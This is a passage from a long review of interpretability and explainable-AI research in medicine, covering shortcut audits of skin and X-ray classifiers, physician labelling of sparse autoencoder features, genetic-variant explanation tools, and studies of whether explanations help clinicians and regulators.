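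The researchers checked the finding about pinkness directly by tinting 20,260 images. Pinker images made a classifier called DeepDerm more likely to predict "benign" and the app Scanoma more likely to predict "malignant", as the dermatologists' notes had implied. The researchers could not check most of the other differences this way, because nobody has a reliable way to add a feature such as an irregular pigment network without altering something else.

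The audit also shows why a clinician's opinion of a model's reasoning cannot replace a test of its accuracy. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. DeGrave and colleagues add that human evaluators may overlook patterns specific to AI, because they record only what they notice and can describe.

The audit's effects are less clear. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatology professor and senior co-author, said such findings would give developers the chance to correct a problem, but she named no developer who had done so. Several developers had declined to share their full models for the audit.

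### Shortcuts that researchers can find alone, and one that a clinician helped to fix

Some shortcuts are obvious to engineers once a method reveals them. Su-In Lee, whose University of Washington laboratory worked on the skin audit, gave UW News an example in 2025. During the pandemic, many models said to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays were nearly perfect on some datasets and much worse on images from other hospitals. Lee's group found that the models were using text marks in the corners of the images.

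Doctors insert a tube called a chest drain to treat a *pneumothorax*, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. A drain on an X-ray therefore often means that somebody has already found the pneumothorax. A model that relies on drains to detect the condition can score well in testing and still miss the untreated patients who most need it. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a clinician pointed out this possible shortcut and asked an AI coding agent to build a model that depended less on drains. The agent used predicted labels for the presence of a drain to guide the training, and the dependence fell markedly.

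Unlike the skin audit, this case shows that a clinician's advice changed a model. It is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability research, because a clinician who knows how doctors treat a pneumothorax can suspect this shortcut without looking inside a model. Interpretability methods would be more useful for finding faults that neither clinicians nor engineers would think to look for.

### Naming a model's internal features

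Researchers can use an SAE to look for such faults, but someone has to work out what its features represent. Metzger and colleagues worry that physicians will disagree. In their hypothetical example, one physician might label a heart feature "myocardial infarction" and another might label it "unstable angina".

This disagreement could be useful. One of the terms that activate the feature is "troponin", a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Doctors rely heavily on it to tell the two conditions apart because it rises in an infarction but not in unstable angina. A feature that responds to the word "troponin", whatever the result, fits both diagnoses and might be better named "possible heart attack". To check whether this feature does so, a researcher could compare its activation on notes with raised and normal troponin results, a test that a physician would think of sooner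 than an engineer.

Metzger and colleagues propose several ways to handle disagreement between physicians over labels. Physicians would first practise on shared examples with a written rubric and record a reason for each label. A senior colleague would settle only cases that stayed ambiguous. Researchers would keep the spread of opinions in the data, so that a feature could be labelled 60% "infarction" and 40% "angina", and would train models to represent that uncertainty. Where a single label is needed, they would give more weight to physicians who label consistently and whose reasons a model can learn from, rather than take a simple majority vote.

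They also want researchers to report how well the physicians agree. A common statistic for this is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two physicians each call 70 of 100 features "cardiac" and agree on 80 of the 100. They would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them by chance alone, so κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52. Although they agreed on 80% of the features, they achieved only about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

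The article by Metzger and colleagues is a viewpoint and reports no experiment. They did not ask any physicians to label features, so the article provides no evidence of how often physicians disagree or whether these remedies help.

### Who pays for the names?

Metzger and colleagues suggest that medical institutions share the work, partly to include a wider range of physicians and partly because of the cost. They estimate that an SAE trained on tens of billions of activations needs 500 to 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, at $2 to $4 an hour. They put the price of a single SAE at $1,000 to $4,000, and that of a larger series of experiments at more than $10,000. (At their own rates, a 3,000-hour run would cost $6,000 to $12,000, so the lower range fits only the shorter runs.)

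Physicians' time could easily cost more, although the viewpoint gives no figure for it. An ordinary SAE might have 16,384 features. One physician would need 410 hours to name them all at a minute and a half per feature, which is about how long the dermatologists spent on each pair of images. At $100 an hour, one opinion on each feature would cost $41,000.

This is one reason researchers often ask a language model to name the features. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, did so for MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. GPT-4o read text from cases that activated each feature and from cases that did not, then proposed a name. A language model used that name to predict whether the feature would be active in new cases. The researchers scored these predictions with F1,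 which combines the share of active cases that were correctly identified with the share of "active" predictions that were correct. Only 288 of the 16,384 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75. Almost half scored below 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Some of the good names were clinically specific, such as one for the placement or removal of chest tubes. Many of the poor ones were vague, such as "Comparison of current imaging findings to prior studies". The researchers gave GPT-4o only text because other studies had questioned how well such models read X-rays, so a low score does not prove that a feature is meaningless. A radiologist looking at the images might recognise some of the features that GPT-4o could not name.

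In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues also used a language model to name features, although most of them work in Stanford's radiology department. A hospital could combine the two approaches by having radiologists check only the 288 best-scoring features in MAIRA-2, which would take them about seven hours each at the same pace. But they would never see the features that a language model cannot describe, which might include an unfamiliar shortcut.

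### Labels without a clinician on the team

In *Beyond Explainability*, Khosravi, a radiology resident at Yale, says radiology has an advantage because if a feature seems to represent a pneumothorax, researchers can check it against radiologists' annotations. A team in Greece has done something similar in pathology, with no pathologists among the authors.

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, studied prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by the shape and arrangement of the glands. The team trained an SAE with 2,048 features on biopsy images. They then used a public dataset in which three pathologists had outlined structures on each tissue sample. For each small patch of tissue, they trained the system to predict the fraction of pathologists who had marked a given structure, so a patch on which the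 pathologists disagreed kept a value of one third or two thirds. This is close to what Metzger and colleagues recommend. The team named 69 features this way, covering six of the nine structures the pathologists had outlined. The other three structures had too few patches on which at least two pathologists agreed.

The researchers then tested whether their grading model used the named features. When they set the features for one pattern of cancer to zero, the model's predictions of that pattern fell by 49% to 98%. Removing the named features always had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets of equally active features. The features for cribriform glands, a structure associated with worse outcomes, also identified these glands in biopsies from another hospital, with an AUROC of 0.849.

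The team adjusted the SAE during training to fit the pathologists' outlines, so the match between the features and these names did not arise entirely on its own. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the strong claim that interpretability research needs clinicians on the team. Zafeiriou and colleagues all work in a department of digital systems, and they got what they needed from a good public dataset. But pathologists had already done the clinical work for that dataset by outlining the structures. Most of medicine has no such dataset, and a dataset of known structures is little help in interpreting a feature that matches none of them.

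Researchers can also replace human labels with biological measurements. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) compares SAE features with maps of gene activity in the same tissue, which show where 52 kinds of cell are. The method works well for some cells, such as the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, and hardly at all for others, such as mast cells. It can show that a feature follows a certain kind of cell, but a pathologist still has to say whether a diagnosis should depend on that cell. Pathologists did take part in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026), which the benchmark paper cites. They interpreted the sparse features of a model called Virchow2, and the researchers used these features to audit and steer the model.

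### Judging whether a finding matters for care

Whether a correctly named feature is a concern depends on how the model will be used. Caruana notes that the asthma pattern is correct for some purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths should keep it, because asthmatic patients with pneumonia do die less often under current care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit must remove it.

The dermatologists in the skin audit met the same difficulty. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes brown spots on the surrounding skin, but they can be a sign of sun exposure, a risk factor. A classifier that uses them may be relying on useful information or a misleading cue, depending on who its patients are. Soham Gadgil, a doctoral student in Lee's laboratory, told UW News that clinicians advise the group on what to explain, whether an explanation is correct, and whether it will be useful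 to patients and clinicians. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) of Google likewise propose that experts from several disciplines interpret the visual cues associated with a model's predictions.

Bouzid and colleagues suggest that steering could make MAIRA-2, a model that drafts radiology reports, leave out findings that it reports unreliably. This would remove some false statements from the draft, along with some true ones. Whether that is safer depends on whether the radiologist takes a missing finding to mean that the patient does not have it, which only people who use the reports can answer. The choice is hypothetical for now because steering worked for only some features.

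### Goodfire, Mayo Clinic and EVEE

Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced that it would study models of DNA with Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, combining its own methods with Mayo's medical expertise. The goals included finding new signs of disease and detecting spurious correlations.

The partners chose a real clinical problem. Genetic tests often find a *variant* (a difference in a person's DNA) whose effect on health is unknown. ClinVar, a public database, lists about 4.2 million variants and labels roughly 2 million of them "uncertain significance". A doctor can do little with such a result, and a child with symptoms of a rare disease may wait years for a diagnosis.

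Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes the method, which starts from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all the main branches of life. The researchers gave Evo 2 the normal and altered sequences for each variant, then trained a probe on the difference between the two sets of activations to predict whether the variant causes disease. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 variants that change a single letter of DNA, and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which it had not been trained on.

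To explain the predictions, the team trained more probes to recognise known biological features, such as the sites where a cell cuts and joins its genetic messages. They measured how much each variant changed these probes' outputs, and a language model turned the results into a written explanation. The Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE), a free website, provides predictions and explanations for all 4.2 million variants.

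An AUROC of 0.997 is excellent, but it comes from variants whose effects other people had already classified. Doctors need help with the uncertain variants, where the evidence is often thin or contradictory, and the probe may do worse on them. A fairer test would use variants that laboratories once listed as uncertain but have since classified, and that were not in the probe's training data.

Goodfire also had a language model rate the explanations for 154 variants with high-confidence entries in ClinVar on how well they covered the mechanism, their accuracy and their specificity. They averaged 3.8 out of 5, against 2.8 for explanations written from basic information about the variant alone, so the probes seem to improve the explanations. But well-studied variants are also the most likely to appear in a language model's training data, and an AI judge cannot establish whether a genetic counsellor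 would find an explanation useful or be misled by it.

Goodfire does not say what Mayo's clinicians did in the project. They may have helped to choose the problem or checked examples. The project certainly drew on clinical knowledge through ClinVar, where laboratories and expert groups record their judgements about variants, much as the prostate study drew on it through the pathologists' outlines. Goodfire also does not describe any test in patient care. It calls the explanations hypotheses that need expert review, and says that laboratory experiments are the necessary next step.

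Such caution is sensible because a patient might consider surgery to remove healthy organs if their doctor came to believe that an uncertain variant in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, was harmful. A clinical geneticist would want to know how often the probe is wrong at the score that would prompt a discussion of surgery, and an AUROC does not provide this.

Mayo discloses a financial interest in the technology and says it will use any revenue for patient care, education and research. This interest casts little doubt on the AUROC, because other researchers can test the predictions against ClinVar, which is public. It matters more for judgements that only a hospital can make, such as whether the explanations are good enough to use with patients. Mayo could earn money from a favourable answer, so a hospital with no stake in the product should make that judgement.

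### Partnerships in other specialties

Goodfire has a comparable project in neurology with Prima Mente, which trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. According to Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, the researchers looked inside the model and found that it relied mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood. The much simpler classifier they built from this finding also worked on an independent group of patients, where it outperformed earlier kinds of biomarker.

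This is a more concrete result than a written explanation, because a laboratory can measure fragment lengths without using the original model. The way a laboratory stores and processes blood can also affect fragment lengths, so someone who knows the field still has to check that samples from patients and healthy volunteers were handled alike. The success in a second group makes such an error less likely. A neurologist would then have to judge whether the test adds anything to existing blood tests for Alzheimer's.

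Research groups have done most of the interpretability work in radiology and pathology. Bouzid and colleagues work in Microsoft's health research unit, Wesp and colleagues mostly in a university radiology department, and Kim and colleagues in a computer science school and a biology laboratory. According to *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025), researchers rarely test their explanations of medical image models because joint work between medical and AI experts is complicated and the field has no agreed methods for showing that an explanation is wrong. Closer ties between these groups and hospitals would therefore solve only part of the problem.

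## Do developers, clinicians and regulators want the same explanation?

Developers, clinicians and regulators can work closely together and still disagree about what an explanation is for, because they have different decisions to make. Developers have to find out whether a model has learned something wrong, clinicians have to decide whether to believe a prediction about one patient, often within minutes, and regulators have to judge whether the model is safe enough for everyone it is meant for. Three projects that brought some of these groups together support this account, though they were small. The projects used XAI methods and simple charts, so they offer no direct evidence about probes, SAEs or steering.

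### Understanding the model or judging the patient

When an aneurysm bursts and bleeds around the brain, part of the brain can later lose its blood supply, a complication called delayed cerebral ischaemia. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed the design of a system that predicts this complication up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors and nurses from a 12-bed intensive care unit at University Hospital Zurich took part in the design for about a year.

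The researchers surveyed 95 clinicians, ran a focus group with three clinicians and three developers, and held 11 interviews. They report 112 participants, which is the sum of these numbers, so they may have counted some people twice. Only four participants were developers. In the survey, clinicians rated their intention to use the system at 6.37 out of 7 on average. The differences between the groups appeared in the interviews. In seven of these, clinicians thought aloud while looking at a prototype.

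The developers believed clinicians had to understand what the model was doing, so they displayed SHAP scores for its inputs. A bar chart covered facts known on admission, such as the severity of the bleed, and a heatmap showed how blood measurements had pushed the risk up or down over time. One senior doctor found the bar chart sensible but had no use for the heatmap, saying "I am not a mathematician". This doctor wanted to know what the staff had done on a day when the risk was high, whether the patient had gone on to develop the complication, and whether mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull, would bring the risk down. Bienefeld and colleagues conclude that the developers wanted to make the model understandable, while the clinicians wanted to check whether its results were clinically plausible.

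The two groups also trusted different sources. The developers considered the data the most reliable guide because the model had picked out the most predictive factors. The clinicians treated the prediction as one piece of evidence alongside what they learned by examining the patient. For example, a patient who can no longer move an arm may be in serious trouble, but the system could not take this into account. A junior doctor suggested adding a field for such findings.

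A better chart would not have met these requests, because the model had no information from the physical examination and had learned only which measurements tend to accompany the complication. If a doctor entered a lower value for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the risk score might fall, but treating the kidneys would not necessarily protect the brain. Bienefeld and colleagues therefore saw limited use for "what if" questions in this system, although clinicians were asking them.

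### Watching clinicians use a prediction

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows a team in Trondheim, Norway, over 18 months. The team's developers made the same assumption as those in Zurich. Their model predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video of the infant moving. Specialists usually can't make a confident diagnosis until a child is between one and two, but treatment works better if it starts earlier.

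The developers had tried XAI methods on the model, but the explanations did not satisfy clinicians. Asking clinicians what they wanted did not help either, because they were busy and found it hard to imagine using an AI system. The developers therefore gave three clinicians only the prediction, to see what they would ask.

For the first infant, the model predicted a 1% risk, and the clinicians agreed and asked no questions. For the second, the model again predicted 1%, but the clinicians had seen slightly worrying signs. The specialist among them asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video. Around this time, the researchers also watched the three clinicians disagree about an infant. One clinician replayed ten seconds of video three times, pointing and barely speaking, until the others saw what she saw.

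This gave the developers the idea of graphing the predicted risk in each five-second window of the video. When the third infant scored 8%, the clinicians went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the graph rose, and noticed a clenched fist. They knew that a clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own. They used the graph in much the same way for most of the remaining infants.

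The eighth infant was the only case of serious disagreement. The model predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians had judged the risk low. The specialist watched the video again and carried out a further movement assessment, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues use this case to develop the idea of *evaluative requirements*. These specify what evidence a system must show, and what users must be able to do with it, so that they can test the system's output against their own assessment. The idea builds on Tim Miller's proposal for *evaluative AI*, in which a system presents evidence for and against several possibilities instead of recommending and justifying one answer. The Norwegian graph only partly follows this approach, because the system still produced a single risk score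 and no evidence against it.

European law ordinarily bars hospitals from using unapproved medical devices. The system was unapproved, so the team could test it only as research. The head of the clinic permitted them to include ten infants, and they recruited nine. They could show clinicians a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. This rule protected the infants, but it means that the study cannot show how the graph affects clinicians who are still undecided, and who are probably more likely to over-rely on it. The general agreement is also weak evidence for the model, because about nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy.

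The graph can also mislead. It shows when the predicted risk rose but not why, so the clenched fist was the clinicians' own explanation. The model might have responded to something else, such as a change in the camera angle. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an *illusion of understanding*, in which clinicians believe that the system reasons as they do and give its output too much weight, or assume that they have missed something whenever its output differs from their own judgement. The specialist's first thought about the eighth infant was to ask what she had missed.

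The developers still had good reason to look inside the model. Several felt responsible for its predictions, and some were parents. They wanted to know which patterns it had found before they trusted it with infants. They later realised they had assumed clinicians wanted the same. Someone needs to check whether the camera angle affects the model's predictions, but it shouldn't be a clinician in the middle of an examination.

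Two of the paper's co-authors were informants in the study, although their colleagues collected and analysed the data. The university, the hospital and one of these two co-authors may profit if the system goes on sale. These interests matter most for the claim that clinicians trusted the system. The finding that clinicians did not ask for XAI is more convincing, because it surprised the team's XAI specialist.

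### New patterns or established knowledge

The developers in Zurich hoped their model would reveal unknown patterns. The clinicians said they would trust it only if it relied on knowledge from clinical studies. They accepted the standard grades for the severity of a bleed, but one doctor wondered whether a high white blood cell count was just a random correlation. Another had similar doubts about creatinine, but added that if the machine was right, they would have discovered a new biomarker.

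The doubts were reasonable. The final model had an AUROC of 0.747, and the developers had used records of only 143 patients to select the most useful of about 60 factors. With so few patients, some factors will look useful by chance.

However, plausibility is an unreliable test. Relying on it can lead clinicians to accept a mistake that looks familiar or reject something true. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis detection system whose alerts had to wait until patients showed symptoms because clinicians did not trust earlier ones, a delay that loses part of the benefit of an early warning.

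*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar et al., 2025) describes four workshops held by a working group that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) convened. At the workshops, regulators, clinicians and data scientists discussed three models that predict heart attacks. The group had 18 members, five of them from the MHRA.

The data scientists showed the group a LIME chart for a patient whom a neural network had wrongly classed as high-risk with 97% confidence. The chart's main reasons included the patient's age (over 75), an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease, a previous stroke and a high weight. These are all real risk factors, so a clinician who checked the reasons would have found nothing wrong.

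The confidence figure was misleading too. Only 43% of the network's high-risk predictions in testing were correct. Before showing clinicians a figure such as 97%, developers should check how many patients with roughly that score were truly high-risk. The group considered it more dangerous to confidently call a high-risk patient low-risk than to raise a false alarm.

### What the regulators wanted

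All three models were trained on the same records of 10,000 synthetic patients, which imitate the records of real patients in general practice. Logistic regression is the simplest. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, is harder to follow, and a neural network is harder still.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | High-risk predictions that were correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
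| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The regulators preferred simpler models if they performed about as well as complex ones. Logistic regression equalled or beat the neural network on every measure, so it could be chosen over the network without losing performance. That left a choice between logistic regression and the random forest, which was clearly more accurate. The group applied LIME only to the neural network, the model that was hardest to explain and that there was least reason to use.

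The regulators also valued rankings of the inputs that mattered most to each model overall. In the logistic regression, a variable labelled "angina heart attack" multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 53, and the next most important, an irregular heartbeat, multiplied them by 4. A clinician who sees this ranking should ask whether the top variable partly records the event the model is supposed to predict. The rankings also differed between models, with weight and blood pressure in the random forest's top five, and rheumatoid arthritis and living in the north-east of England in the logistic regression's. The regulators concluded that developers should compare several models before choosing one, and ask clinicians whether the leading inputs make sense for the intended use.

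The regulators were much less interested in explanations of single predictions, apart from whether clinicians could use them safely. They wanted to know which groups of patients a model performed poorly for, and wanted the documentation to name those groups.

The clinicians cared more about overall performance and whether a regulator had approved the model. They wanted a short briefing on its data and clinical assumptions before they started using it, and explanations of single predictions that they could take in quickly. The data scientists found the LIME charts simple, but the clinicians said it would take too long to work out how a combination of bars added up to a high or low risk. They had similar complaints about a chart of counterfactuals, which showed that the model would rate one high-risk patient as low-risk if he were younger and had no angina or diabetes.

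Even so, both groups wanted someone to check the model's main inputs against medical knowledge, and both worried about confident errors. The working group was also only a handful of people from one agency, and their opinions in a workshop are not the same as the formal requirements that a manufacturer has to meet.

The MHRA has since taken up the question for language models, which have no fixed list of inputs to rank, through its AI Airlock programme. In the programme, regulators and companies test AI medical devices together. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered seven technologies (MHRA, *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026). The MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* describes a workshop where people from the NHS, government, universities and industry discussed how much explanation different groups need and drew up recommendations for the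 agency's guidance.

### What eight clinicians and ten records can establish

Alattal and colleagues also ran a pilot study with eight clinicians from outside the working group. Each clinician judged ten synthetic records. For each record, they made their own diagnosis, then saw the neural network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations, and could revise their diagnosis.

At first, the majority of clinicians were right about six of the ten patients. They recognised all five high-risk patients, but also classed four of the five low-risk patients as high-risk. The network was right about eight patients. It disagreed with the majority on six, and the clinicians switched to its answer on five of those. Their accuracy improved overall, but for one high-risk patient they replaced a correct diagnosis with the network's wrong one, which the regulators saw as a sign of overreliance.

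The improvement is weak evidence about accuracy in a clinic. The researchers had chosen the records to include eight correct predictions and two errors. Half of the patients were at high risk, compared with roughly one in seven in the full dataset, judging by the models' test results. In the pilot, four of the network's five high-risk predictions (80%) were correct, compared with 43% in the full test. The patients were also synthetic, so the clinicians could not examine or question them.

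The pilot also cannot show that the explanations helped. Every clinician saw the explanations together with the prediction and the confidence score, so any of the three could have changed their minds. Separating these effects requires a controlled trial in which some clinicians see only the prediction.

All eight clinicians said that the explanations made them more confident in their diagnoses, particularly when the explanations matched what they already knew. But greater confidence is desirable only when the diagnosis is right. Measuring overreliance would have required many wrong predictions, and the study had only two, one of which the clinicians followed. If those two were a random sample of the network's errors, a 95% confidence interval for the share of errors that clinicians would follow would run from about 1% to 99%.

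A somewhat larger study points in the same direction. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to review ten real Covid-19 cases each, with predictions of whether the patient needed to be in hospital. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the 100 predictions, although the researchers had deliberately made half of them wrong, so they must have accepted at least 36 wrong predictions. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, so some of these may have been defensible. This study also had no comparison group without explanations.

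### Are the charts too hard to read?

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of what hospital staff think of such systems. The Zurich study is one of the 16, so the review is not fully independent of it. In nine of the studies, clinicians used explanations to check whether a prediction was right. In eight, they wanted information they could act on, such as which of the patient's risk factors a doctor could change. Van Dort and colleagues note that developers had not designed most of the models for that purpose.

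They also found that clinicians in four studies had trouble understanding SHAP charts or scores. But other interviews suggest that the chart's design and a short introduction make a large difference. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart specialists and other professionals three explanations of the same prediction about a patient with heart failure. Twelve ranked SHAP first, ahead of counterfactuals and a method called Anchors, which gives a simple rule. Some did not know what a SHAP value was until the interviewer explained it, but then most found the coloured bars easy to read. The clinicians in Pavia, who had watched a training video, also preferred SHAP overall.

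These results are compatible with those from Zurich, where the senior doctor accepted a bar chart and rejected a heatmap. The German chart had only seven inputs, all laboratory values that the participants interpret routinely. But Haas and colleagues asked for opinions about a single patient and did not test whether any of the charts helped people notice a wrong prediction. Doctors can also misread a display. In one study reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues, doctors wrongly assumed that a severity score for a chest X-ray was partly based on the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, which were displayed nearby.

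Some clinicians care less about explanations than developers might expect. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians saw alerts about patients who were getting worse, with explanations from two methods that disagreed about the reasons. The disagreement did not concern them much, because they would assess the patient anyway. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. However, the alert was correct in every scenario, so the interviews cannot show whether clinicians would be as relaxed about conflicting explanations when the prediction was wrong.

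*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024), a synthesis of interview research, found that people considered explanations especially crucial when the AI disagreed with the clinician. Some clinicians in that research doubted that AI needed to provide explanations at all, since they could hardly explain some of their own diagnoses.

Clinicians also differ from one another. In Pavia, infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable method in 72% of cases, but emergency doctors chose it in only 44%. In another 36%, the emergency doctors chose a method that produces a decision tree, which one of them compared to emergency doctors' mental flowcharts. The Australian clinicians thought that junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff. Rahman and colleagues add that the need should fade as people get used to a tool, but they interviewed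 each person only once and did not observe this.

### What to ask before choosing a method

The clearest recurring difference is between explaining a model as a whole and helping someone judge one prediction. The developers in Zurich and Trondheim and the regulators in the MHRA's group mostly wanted to understand the model, while the clinicians mostly wanted help with the patient. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025) reports a similar difference. Feedback from experienced gastroenterologists indicated that the explanations were not ready for the clinic, though the researchers thought they could be useful to developers.

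Across studies, clinicians also relied on the patient and on established knowledge. Nine of the 14 Australian clinicians wanted details such as medical history alongside the prediction, and in 11 of the 16 studies reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues, clinicians were more willing to accept predictions that matched what they knew. There is much less evidence about the other groups. It comes from two small teams of developers and a few regulators in one country.

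A researcher should therefore begin with the decision each group has to make. Developers can say which fault they suspect and what they would change if they found it. Suppose the developers of the assistant that sorts patients' messages suspect that it misses a swollen lip when the patient plays it down. They need a way to test this across many messages, which a chart for the nurse would not give them. They could, for example, rewrite the messages in a more worried tone or examine the model's activations.

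Asking clinicians questions may produce little on its own, as the Norwegian team found. It is better to give them a rough prototype with realistic cases, including some the model gets wrong, and watch what they do. The researcher can then ask how much time they have, what they know about the patient that the model doesn't, and what they would do next if they disagreed with it. The nurse might want the sentence about the swollen lips highlighted, with the patient's new prescription beside it, so she can decide whether to call.

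Regulators can say which claim the explanation has to support, for which patients, and whether a simpler model would be enough. If the manufacturer claims that the assistant is safe for people starting a new medicine, the regulator would want to know how often it misses urgent messages from those people and whether its errors follow a pattern. Highlighted sentences will not prove that the assistant is safe for them.

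Patients may need yet another kind of explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026), a review, recommends telling them in everyday words what their result means, how uncertain it is and whether it changes their options.

If nobody in a group can name a decision that an explanation would change, the team should probably work on making the predictions more accurate instead.

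## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Explanations sometimes improve clinicians' decisions, but they have not reliably protected clinicians from a model's mistakes. To measure an explanation's effect, researchers have to compare clinicians who work without AI, clinicians who see only a model's answer, and clinicians who see the answer with an explanation. The MHRA group's pilot did not include clinicians who saw only the answer.

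In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with 457 clinicians in 13 US states, using one model that worked normally and others deliberately biased. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 US radiologists with advice from GPT-4. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working without AI.

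| Experiment | Explanation | AI answer alone | AI answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | Highlighted parts of the X-ray | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Highlighted parts of the X-ray | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| Neurosurgeons | Highlighted parts of the scan | +5.2 | +6.0 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | +5.0 | +12.2 |
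| Spitzer and colleagues | List of five possible diagnoses | +5.0 | +2.5 |

Only the step-by-step reasoning produced a clear gain over the answer alone. The neurosurgeons read each scan first without AI, then with the AI's answer, and finally with the explanation. Even with this extra look at the scan, the further gain of 0.8 points was not statistically significant.

### Explanations of a biased model

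In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who treated hospital patients read short cases of people with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's predictions. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations.

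According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could have ignored the prediction. But the explanations recovered only 2.3 (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2) of the 11.3 points that the clinicians lost. Even at the top of that range, more than a third of the loss would have remained.

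The dermatologists who audited skin-image classifiers were much better at noticing irrelevant features. They compared hundreds of images to find out what the classifiers relied on, whereas these clinicians were diagnosing one patient at a time. A wrongly highlighted bone may be easier to recognise as a fault when it appears on fifty X-rays than when it appears on one. If this explains the difference, clinicians' knowledge is more useful in an audit before release than at the bedside.

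### Influence on prescriptions

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied a decision with no agreed right answer. It asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw different patients under four conditions: no help, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, and the AI's doses with a display of the inputs that had most influenced them.

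The AI's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without help, compared with 85 ml when it came with an explanation. For the other drug, the average shift was the same with and without the explanation. The explanation therefore did not increase the AI's influence, although we cannot tell from the experiment whether the changed doses were better for patients. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the doses alone may already have persuaded every doctor who could be persuaded. Some doctors also said that the listed inputs made little physiological sense.

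The doctors who rated the explanations as more useful followed the explained advice no more closely than the others did. So although interviews and surveys about which explanations clinicians prefer can help a designer make a chart that people are willing to read, they can't establish that the chart changes a decision.

The advice itself can have a large effect on clinicians' decisions. In a simulated intensive care unit, doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing an AI's suggestions, some of which were unsafe (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

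### Language models that show their reasoning

A language model can explain its diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to check than a heat map. Spitzer and colleagues gave every radiologist the same 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked without AI, and a second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation. A third saw the model's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short reason. The fourth saw a *chain of thought*, a step-by-step account of how the model arrived at its diagnosis. The fourth group's accuracy was 7.2 percentage points higher than the second's, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

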